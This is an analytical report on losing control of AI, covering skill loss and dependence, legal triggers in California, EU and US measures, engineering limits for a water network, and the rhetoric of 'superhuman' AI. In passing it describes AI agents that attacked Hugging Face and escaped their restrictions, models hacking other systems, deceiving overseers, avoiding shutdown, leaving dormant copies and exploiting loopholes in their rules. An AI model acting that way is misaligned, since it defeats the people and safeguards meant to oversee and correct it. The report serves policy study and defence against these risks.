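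The doctors still performed every examination themselves, while the AI software marked suspicious areas on a screen. If the software did cause the decline, people's skills might begin to fade well before they hand over any decisions to AI.

Evidence from outside medicine is weaker. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more rated their own critical thinking lower, but people who dislike careful thinking may use AI more. Some researchers worry that the loss of such skills will spread through institutions and leave nobody able to oversee AI in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues call effects on that scale highly speculative.

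People may also never acquire a skill. Kulveit and colleagues argue that students and employers will stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it, even if AI cannot yet do so. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years, or possibly ten. Had medical schools taken his advice, hospitals would have run short of radiologists long before they could do without them. An exaggerated belief in AI's ability would have created dependence, so the devaluing of human abilities that worries Vallor can also have practical consequences.

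### Whether people could reverse course

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. People who lose their livelihoods tend to resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did so in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so they are unlikely to become dependent on it at the same speed or in the same way.

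Kulveit and colleagues are less fatalistic than this criticism suggests. They think people can still intervene, and propose taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect companies to evade costly rules, and countries that restrict AI to become weaker than those that don't. They also think automated surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective. That would make reversal much harder, though this assumes AI can reliably predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the early revolts were often short-lived.

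Lock-in can also end. One of Jedlička's examples is the railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty incompatible gauges. In 1886 companies across the South converted about 11,500 miles of track in roughly 36 hours. They had a commercial reason to convert, since their trains could then run on other companies' lines, and they had tens of thousands of workers who knew how to move a rail. A society trying to give up AI might have neither a commercial reason to do so nor enough people with the necessary skills.

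A more general objection is that people have depended on earlier technologies without losing control of them. A modern city cannot do without electricity, but engineers know how to run the grid and voters can change how governments regulate it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complex work. AI may compete with people at nearly every cognitive task, so displaced workers would have no other work to move into. This reply is reasonable but depends on a forecast about what AI will be able to do. If AI remained poor at many valuable tasks, people could move into those, as they have before.

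Tasks that AI could not do would also give people power. Suppose AI did 95 per cent of the work in an economy but only people could repair the power stations and make new chips. Those workers could stop the economy by going on strike. To remove that power for good, AI and robots would have to do nearly all essential work, including maintaining themselves, and do it well enough to get through emergencies. They would need roughly human ability across a very wide range of tasks, at a price no worker could match. This is far more than the land registry's software can do, but it does not require beating the best people at any task.

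## What each version of the argument asks of law and engineering

A water company that expects an AI system to make mistakes can limit what the system controls. Those limits help much less if the system can break through them, and they don't stop the company's engineers from forgetting how to run the network themselves. Malfunction, resistance and dependence therefore require different measures, and someone can accept one version of the loss-of-control argument without supporting the measures that go with another.

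### Matching the measure to the danger

If AI is dangerous because it is unreliable, it helps to restrict where people use it, limit what it can access and demand evidence that it works before it does anything hazardous. None of this requires a forecast about superhuman AI.

A system that resists correction may look for a way around a safeguard. If it were capable enough to succeed, it would be safer not to build it, or to pause during training and test whether it was becoming dangerous. Such limits also need international agreement because, as Stix and colleagues point out, a permanent loss of control could begin in one country and affect all the others. To avoid depending on AI, people have to keep the skills and equipment to do the work without it.

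Gruetzemacher (2026) makes a similar distinction in emergency planning in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic safeguards that engineers install in advance, like the trading pause that halted the Flash Crash, and they work because an accident stops once something breaks the connection driving it. He recommends increasingly drastic measures against a hostile AI, from closer monitoring to shutting down power supplies. People would have to remove the threat before restoring what they had shut down, because a hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines. He argues that governments can introduce circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas the drastic measures need authorisation at the national security level.

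Gruetzemacher classes gradual dependence as an accident, but circuit breakers do not suit it. A market can do without a trading program for a few seconds, but if a pensions agency has nobody left to calculate pensions, disconnecting its AI would cause the harm. His advice on resilience, such as securing food supplies and backup power in advance, suits dependence better.

He also denies that people would have to outwit a superintelligence to contain it. Some protections, such as an emergency power switch that only a person can operate, rely on physical or mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. An AI might still persuade that person, but trying would risk failure or exposure. So even people who fear superintelligence have a reason to support ordinary engineering as well as limits on development.

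### A framework without a capability threshold

Many safety policies rely on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which developers must add safeguards. Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, would ideally base policy on capabilities too. But experts have not agreed on what the thresholds should be, and several moderate abilities might be dangerous together. Their framework therefore concentrates on three things that people decide:

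- **Deployment context** is the task together with its setting. An AI that transcribes an army's old documents works in the same setting as one that helps to select targets, but its mistakes matter far less.
- **Affordances** are what the system can reach, such as the internet, an email account or another AI system.
- **Permissions** are what it may do with them. A system might be able to read a social media site without being allowed to post there.

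Operators should check whether a fault could spread to other systems, remove every affordance the task doesn't need and grant as few permissions as possible. They should repeat these steps whenever the system or its use changes. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

Permission to sort messages but not delete them, for instance, would have saved Summer Yue's emails, however capable her agent was.

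Stix and colleagues expect competition to tempt operators to relax restrictions, because restrictions make AI less useful. They add that more advanced systems might persuade people to grant them more access, or find a way past the restrictions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got past their restrictions when they reached the internet. A restriction works only if engineers enforce it strongly enough for the system it restrains. An operator can adopt the framework without a capability threshold, but still needs some idea of how capable the system is to judge whether the restrictions will hold.

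### What triggers a legal duty

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers AI models according to the computing power used to train them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Developers of such models must publish a report on each new one by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and the causes it lists include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

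The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it must assess and reduce the risk that people will lose control of a model. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Because the comparison is with other AI models, the leading models would qualify even if they were all less capable than people. Stix and colleagues note that, under the code, a systemic risk should also have a "significant impact on the Union market", so they doubt that the code covers minor mishaps.

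Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), uses the same threshold as California. Developers above it would have to join a government testing programme before releasing a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill had not become law by February 2026, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

The bill also defines "artificial superintelligence", but no developer's duty depends on the definition. Officials would use it in studying whether AI might become superintelligent and how the government could prevent or manage that, possibly through nationalisation. To count, a system must be able to do three things:

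1. work autonomously and effectively for long periods;
2. "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks";
3. potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The word "match" sets a much lower bar than superintelligence in the usual sense. Karnofsky's imagined AI, which can do anything a remote worker can do and no more, might meet the definition. Many systems that a court thought could "plausibly" escape control might meet it too.

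*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar, would ban superintelligence. They announced it on 3 September 2026 without releasing its full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). According to their summary, the ban would cover AI that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

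Some models already on sale match people at a broad range of tasks, so the first part of the definition could ban them. Yet the press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the banned systems "surpass human intelligence", which is a stricter test. Vallor found Bengio's "vast array of tasks" vague, but vagueness matters more in a law that would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. The second part of the definition fits the danger better, because it would apply to an AI that could overthrow governments even if it were poor at most other things, though testing for that ability safely would be hard.

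The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend instead on a system's intended use. According to the European Commission, they apply to AI "intended to be used as safety components" in services such as road traffic, electricity and water. A small model used this way can be high-risk, even though a frontier model that writes a water company's press releases is not.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

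### Guidance for infrastructure operators

The most detailed official advice on unreliable AI in infrastructure is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions, and suggest that operators first ask whether an older technology would do the job. They prefer setups where the control network sends data to the AI but the AI has no permanent connection back into the network.

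The agencies urge caution about AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise operators to test a system away from live equipment first, ask suppliers for a way to switch AI features off, and decide in advance how bad the AI's performance must get before conventional automation or staff take over. But the agencies also warn that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern ordinary business computing. Operators may therefore have no accepted way to get evidence that a system is safe.

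The guidance, all of which is voluntary, also warns that engineers who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. It recommends training them to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. Its list of ten risks does not include an AI that pursues a goal of its own, although some of its precautions would help against one.

### A mid-level model running a water network

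Suppose a company that supplies water to 400,000 people puts a general-purpose model in charge of its pumps, valves and chlorine dosing. The model's developer trained it with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and it is no better at the work than the company's engineers.

If the company were in California, SB 53 would impose no duties on anyone for this model, because its training used a twentieth of the computing power set as the law's threshold. Even if a dosing error killed more than 50 people, the law would not require the developer to report it. The legislature found that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future and that California might then need more legislation. If the company switched to a frontier model, the law would apply, but its duties would fall on the developer, not the company running the pumps.

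The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the same gap. Officials would have to test for threats to critical infrastructure, but only in models above the threshold.

In the EU, the answer depends on what counts as a safety component. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an analysis by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category "a narrow gateway". One of the AI Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. By that description, an AI that monitors for dangerous pressure is high-risk, but one that runs the pumps might not be, even though its failure could do more harm. The Commission's reason for the rule, that a malfunction could endanger people's lives and health, applies to both.

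The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, human involvement does not exempt a system, so the company could not avoid the rules by having an engineer approve each action.

If the model counted as high-risk, its supplier would have to manage its risks, design it for human oversight and show that it was accurate and robust. But the original Act largely exempted systems already in service when these duties began, unless someone significantly changed their design. If the same exemption applies to the new date, a company that installs its system before December 2027 could avoid the rules for years.

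| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | Does it cover the water model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | No |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Probably not |
| AI Act's high-risk rules | Use as a safety component in water supply | Perhaps, from 2 December 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | No |
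| Sanders–Casar ban | Matching people at a broad range of tasks, or ability to disempower humanity | Unclear |
| CISA guidance | Use of AI in operational technology | Yes, but it is voluntary |

Ordinary water law still requires the company to supply safe water, no matter who or what runs the pumps. But that duty does not specify how the company should test an AI system before relying on it.

The company could do a good deal without new law. Suppose its engineers know that the water is safe with 0.5 to 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre. They let the model change the level by at most 0.1 milligrams per litre each hour, and a conventional controller enforces both the range and the hourly limit. If the model malfunctions when the level is 1.0, the level will take at least five hours to reach either end of that range and cannot go beyond it. This works equally well whether the model is better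 or worse than the engineers. But if the model might attack the controller, the engineers would also have to put the controller on separate equipment that the model could not reach.

To avoid depending on AI, the company could run the network without it for one day a month. If the AI saves £2 million a year, twelve days without it would cost about £66,000, plus wages for the staff needed to do the work. A finance director may see this as a waste if the company has not yet had a long failure.

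### Rules for use and rules for development

Rules about where companies use AI may apply too late if the danger arises in the laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began during one of OpenAI's tests. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not have prevented the attack, since the Act exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market.

This objection holds for rules that apply only once a product goes on sale, but regulators can also treat a laboratory as a place where people use AI. Stix and colleagues count AI research as a high-stakes deployment context, alongside infrastructure and defence. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. Developers must normally send the state a summary of these assessments every three months.

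California's reporting rules are weaker. Developers must report a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. A developer would have to report a similar attack only if it fell into another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. That spares developers from reporting trivial faults, but the state may not hear about a near miss that would have warned it of something worse.

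Rules for developers, meanwhile, miss ordinary systems that people use badly, like the water company's model. A threshold based on computing power also becomes less useful as training grows more efficient. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same level of ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

in three years, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition. But lowering the threshold would bring in many harmless models, and the water company would still have no duty to limit what its model can do.

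Lawmakers therefore need both kinds of rule, but the evidence for one is stronger than for the other. Limits on access and permissions are justified if AI is unreliable, which current agents plainly are, and these limits will have prevented accidents even if superintelligence never arrives. A permanent ban on superintelligence depends on the much stronger claim that people could not control it once it existed. If that claim is false, a ban could deprive people of large benefits, but if it is true, limits on permissions may fail, and it may then be too late to introduce a ban.

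Two bills announced in Congress on 3 September 2026 lie at opposite ends of this range. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban, while Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards agency would publish voluntary guidelines for deploying agents, as Common Dreams reports. Mandatory testing during training lies between the two. It requires developers to show that they can still control a model before they make it more capable, so it can be justified without settling whether superintelligence is possible. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would partly do this. Developers would have to join its testing programme once they began training, but the bill would only stop them from releasing a system, not from continuing to train it. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable analysis published by MIRI, calls the bill a step towards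 preventing existential risks, even though MIRI wants a halt.

If a misaligned system behaved well only during such tests, passing them would be weak evidence of safety, but failing them would still be a good reason to stop.

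## What the word "superhuman" does to public debate

Most people meet words like "superhuman" in headlines, advertisements and speeches, where nobody defines them as a law can. Critics claim that the word makes people think less of themselves, promotes the products it is used to warn about, makes the danger seem remote and gives sceptics an easy way to dismiss that danger. Defenders say it conveys why human oversight might fail and how much is at stake. Most of these claims are about cause and effect, so experiments could test them, but few have.

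### Whether the word devalues people

Vallor objects mainly to what people count as intelligence. In her account, researchers once hoped to match the human mind, whereas OpenAI's charter counts only economically valuable work. By that standard, a machine is superhuman if it does such work faster and better than people, and activities with no market price, such as playing with a child, no longer matter. Vallor believes this "slowly corrodes our own self-understanding". People who see themselves as slow machines may then leave their decisions to faster ones. She told Nautilus that societies need confidence in human judgement to deal with climate change, and that AI has revived the authoritarian idea that people are unfit to govern themselves.

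Vallor's evidence is mostly what she hears from audiences. Whenever she says that AI does not really think, someone replies that people don't either, because they only match patterns. These replies show that some people hold this view, but they could have got it from neuroscience or using chatbots. She herself blames the automation of thinking as well as the way people talk about AI.

A survey of 2,000 American adults gives some evidence against Vallor's view. After reading a description of "superhuman AI", 65 per cent said the risk that it would replace human decision-making was a good reason not to develop it, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Fewer would presumably have said so if the description had convinced them that human judgement was obsolete. But Vallor is worried about years of exposure, and people can value human judgement in a survey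 and still defer to a chatbot at work.

She also thinks people can recover what they lose. Following the philosopher Albert Borgmann, she points to the revival of cooking as an art after microwave ovens became common, and hopes that talk of superhuman AI will provoke a similar reaction. Chess is some evidence for her view. People have called the best programs superhuman for years, and millions still follow games between grandmasters. But few people earn their living at chess, so we can learn little from it about how people would feel if AI surpassed them at their jobs.

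### Whether warnings work as advertising

A warning that a product will outperform everyone can also make people want it. Vallor mentions AI tools marketed as "your child's superhuman tutor". If hospitals or armies believed such claims, they might give unreliable systems work that those systems cannot do, which would make the placement premise more likely to be true.

Indirect evidence suggests that praise for AI can weaken support for controlling it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans, in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI adoption. However, those messages promised a benefit, whereas a warning about superhuman AI emphasises danger.

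In the survey of 2,000 adults, a description of superhuman AI persuaded few respondents. They first read about "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and then about superhuman AI, which significantly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Respondents' view | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
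| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Nearly twice as many survey respondents wanted to forbid superhuman AI as wanted to forbid expert-level AI, while the share in favour of developing each was about the same. But 59 per cent said that competition with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A general who hears that a technology is dangerously powerful may want to get it first, and a survey of the public would not show that.

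The survey also doesn't show what effect the word "superhuman" had, because the two descriptions listed different abilities, and the second mentioned "extreme" risks where the first mentioned "significant" ones. The results come from a campaigning organisation, the Future of Life Institute, whose *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) uses them to argue for stronger oversight.

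Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only the word "superhuman". Researchers could show everyone the same description of a system and randomly call it "superhuman AI", "superintelligence" or "advanced AI". They would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 64 and 60 per cent support for restrictions. An older experiment by GovAI, a research organisation, examined what Americans take "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics" to mean, but not "superhuman". In April 2023 the polling company YouGov varied the arguments it gave before asking about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 58 per cent with no argument, 61 per cent with an argument in favour and 60 per cent with arguments on both sides. The arguments made little difference, but all three versions used the same name for the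 technology.

### Whether the danger seems remote

Some people who want stronger rules for AI think apocalyptic warnings fail to move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see how extinction relates to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that people are more concerned about harms closer to everyday life, such as job loss, damaged relationships or poor mental health. But they compared kinds of harm rather than descriptions of AI, so a campaigner could follow their advice and still talk about superhuman AI by warning that it will take people's jobs.

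The public does not seem to see superhuman AI as "remote" in the sense of far in the future. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 49 per cent expected it within five years. The survey's description may have raised that figure, because it included the claim that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. People may also expect superhuman AI soon but be unable to picture what it would do to them.

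The word "superhuman" does clearer harm in argument. When Yann LeCun dismissed the threat from today's AI tools, he assumed that only human-level AI could be gravely dangerous. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticises two well-known 2025 forecasts of doom. He describes their case as a chain from an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to superintelligence and then lethal misalignment, and he challenges each link. If he is right about any link, that chain fails, but arguments about erratic agents in power grids or a society that has forgotten how to work without AI would survive.

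A writer can keep the word "superhuman" and still avoid this weakness by stating each version of the loss-of-control argument separately. A sceptic who denies that superhuman AI is coming then still has to answer the versions that don't mention it.

### Whether it distracts from present harms

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports similar complaints from interviews with researchers. One humanities scholar said that vivid stories make artificial general intelligence easy to discuss, but that it isn't necessarily the greatest risk.

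Bengio says people have asked him to stop warning of catastrophe because he was taking attention away from existing harms to human rights. He answers that nobody asks campaigners to stop talking about climate change for the sake of child labourers. He also thinks the two camps should be allies, because both want governments to regulate AI and both face opposition from the technology industry.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI change what people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read either no headlines or five headlines, with their opening text, about AI's existential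 risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be. Reading the existential headlines, rather than nothing, raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than existential ones.

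One result did fit the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the possibility that some would appear true by chance. After the correction, this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

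These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about present harms, at least in the short term. But people can worry about several things at once, and the experiments did not measure whether warnings of extinction crowd other subjects out of newspapers or parliaments, where space and time are limited. They also varied the kind of risk, not the name for the technology, so they do not show what effect the word "superhuman" has.

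### What the word adds to an explanation

Bengio gives a reason why human oversight might fail even when the overseers are careful. Suppose a company gives an AI a goal and a written list of things it must not do. If the AI can easily reach the goal without breaking the rules on any interpretation, there is no problem. If it can't, it will probably look for an interpretation that permits what it needs to do, as corporate lawyers do with tax law. Governments close tax loopholes after companies find them, but they may not get many chances to do the same with an AI that is better at finding loopholes than the best legal team.

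"Superhuman" is useful here because it implies that the company could not hire reviewers good enough to solve the problem. "Powerful" and "advanced" do not imply this. However, "better than any lawyer at finding loopholes" is more precise, and the company can also see from it which safeguard is likely to fail.

The word "superhuman" is less useful for separating loss of control from ordinary software failure. "Misaligned" marks the difference better, because a superhuman chess program can crash like any other program, and an AI of modest ability can work against its operators. Hoes and Gilardi found that participants' ratings of existential and immediate AI risks formed two distinct groups, so people can already tell some kinds of AI risk apart.

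Bengio has a stronger case about systems that nobody has built yet. He complains that people often discuss AI as if it will never improve. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, he and most other AI researchers did not expect anything like it for decades. Laws and treaties can take years to prepare, so a government that waits for a dangerous system to exist may act too late. Evidence that today's agents are unreliable does not prepare anyone for future agents that are reliable and hostile. People discussing such systems need a way to say that they may be better than humans, and "superhuman" works well enough if the speaker also specifies what they may be better at.

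The word "superhuman" also conveys the stakes poorly, because it describes an ability rather than a danger. AI that is superhuman at Go, for example, threatens nobody. Bengio describes the stakes more directly when he rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should determine what we do. He cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent probability to AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. That estimate may or may not be sound, but readers can dispute it more easily than they can dispute the word "superhuman".

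### A call to ban superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter published in October 2025, depends heavily on the related word "superintelligence". It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The letter has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety calls the signatories the most varied group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians and public figures from both left and right.

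Signatories commit only to supporting the letter's call, but the word defines what they want to ban. Without it, they would be asking for an end to all AI research, even though the letter's introduction says AI tools could bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

The letter's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That definition leaves out an AI that surpasses people only at hacking and strategy, and it seems to leave out a vast population of agents that are each no better than a skilled person. People could be unable to control either. A ban on development also requires companies to predict what a system will be able to do before they finish training it. The word helped unite people who disagree about much else, but lawmakers who wanted to prevent a loss of control would need to cover more than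 the letter does.

### The White House renames AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he thinks "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The aim was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

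The order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, so a program that recommends films now counts as "super intelligence". Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that the term already had a technical meaning. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute and imposes no duties on companies. The order gave Trump's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can adopt one.

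This is the clearest case of the word being used as advertising. It shows the effect the administration hoped the word would have, but not whether the public was persuaded. The renaming has also made the word less useful for singling out the most capable systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the two politicians' proposal as a ban on one type of AI, but in the White House's usage it would sound like a ban on all AI.

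On the day of the order, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out what the companies agreed to do:

- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work
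- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- put an independent committee of the company's board in charge of overseeing them

The one-page accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

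The companies would have promised the same things if the title had said "AI" instead of "super intelligence." The commitments apply to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, whether or not a model outperforms anyone. The commitment on hacking addresses something models had already done several times that year, so it did not need a forecast to justify it.

Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its subjects include risks to finance, energy, transport, emergency services and the water supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. These are close to the dangers that Vallor says people can explain without calling AI superhuman, but the force's name suggests machines far cleverer than the ones already causing concern.

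### One dialogue with two names

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The United States said that both sides had agreed to the term. In its statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026), although it also said it valued Washington's use of the new term.

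The announcements commit the two governments to talks but do not limit what either may build. The difference in names has no practical effect as long as both cover the same subjects. But if officials took "super intelligence" in its older sense, they might think the talks exclude a faulty warning system or an erratic military agent, although either could start a crisis between the two countries. An incident channel is most useful if officials can use it without first deciding how intelligent the machine was.

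### How the advances of 2026 change the choice

Avoiding the word "superhuman" carried little risk of misunderstanding about what AI could do when Vallor published her essay in 2024, but the risk is greater now. In an interview with Nautilus around the time of the essay, she called language models "mindless toasters" and said their reasoning would quickly collapse into nonsense if someone pressed them on it. She was making a point about experience, which a mathematical proof cannot settle. But someone who took her remarks as a guide to performance would not have expected AI to produce computer-checkable mathematical proofs or find nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

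The public already underestimates some abilities that matter for control. In Bryson Gillette's survey, just under half of respondents could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that AI can act to avoid a shutdown. Respondents who knew more about what AI can do were also more cautious. Of the most knowledgeable group, 72 per cent wanted superhuman AI banned or delayed until it was shown to be safe, compared with 49 per cent of the least knowledgeable. The survey doesn't show that knowledge caused the caution, since the groups also differed in age and education, but it provides no evidence that describing AI's abilities accurately makes people eager to adopt it.

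The word "superhuman" may also hide AI's unreliability more than it used to. AI agents still fail at tasks they have done before, and language models advising on nuclear crises often changed their answers when researchers repeated the question. But a reader who hears that a model solves problems no mathematician could solve will naturally assume that it can follow a simple instruction every time.

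Suppose a health minister has to decide whether an AI may repair security flaws in hospital software. She needs to know how well it does each task and how often it fails. If an adviser tells her only that the AI is superhuman, which may be true of how fast it finds flaws, she could install it without supervision, not knowing how often its repairs break something. Another adviser who calls it unreliable may be right about the repairs, but she could then leave the hospitals exposed because he hasn't warned her that criminals with the same model could find the flaws first.
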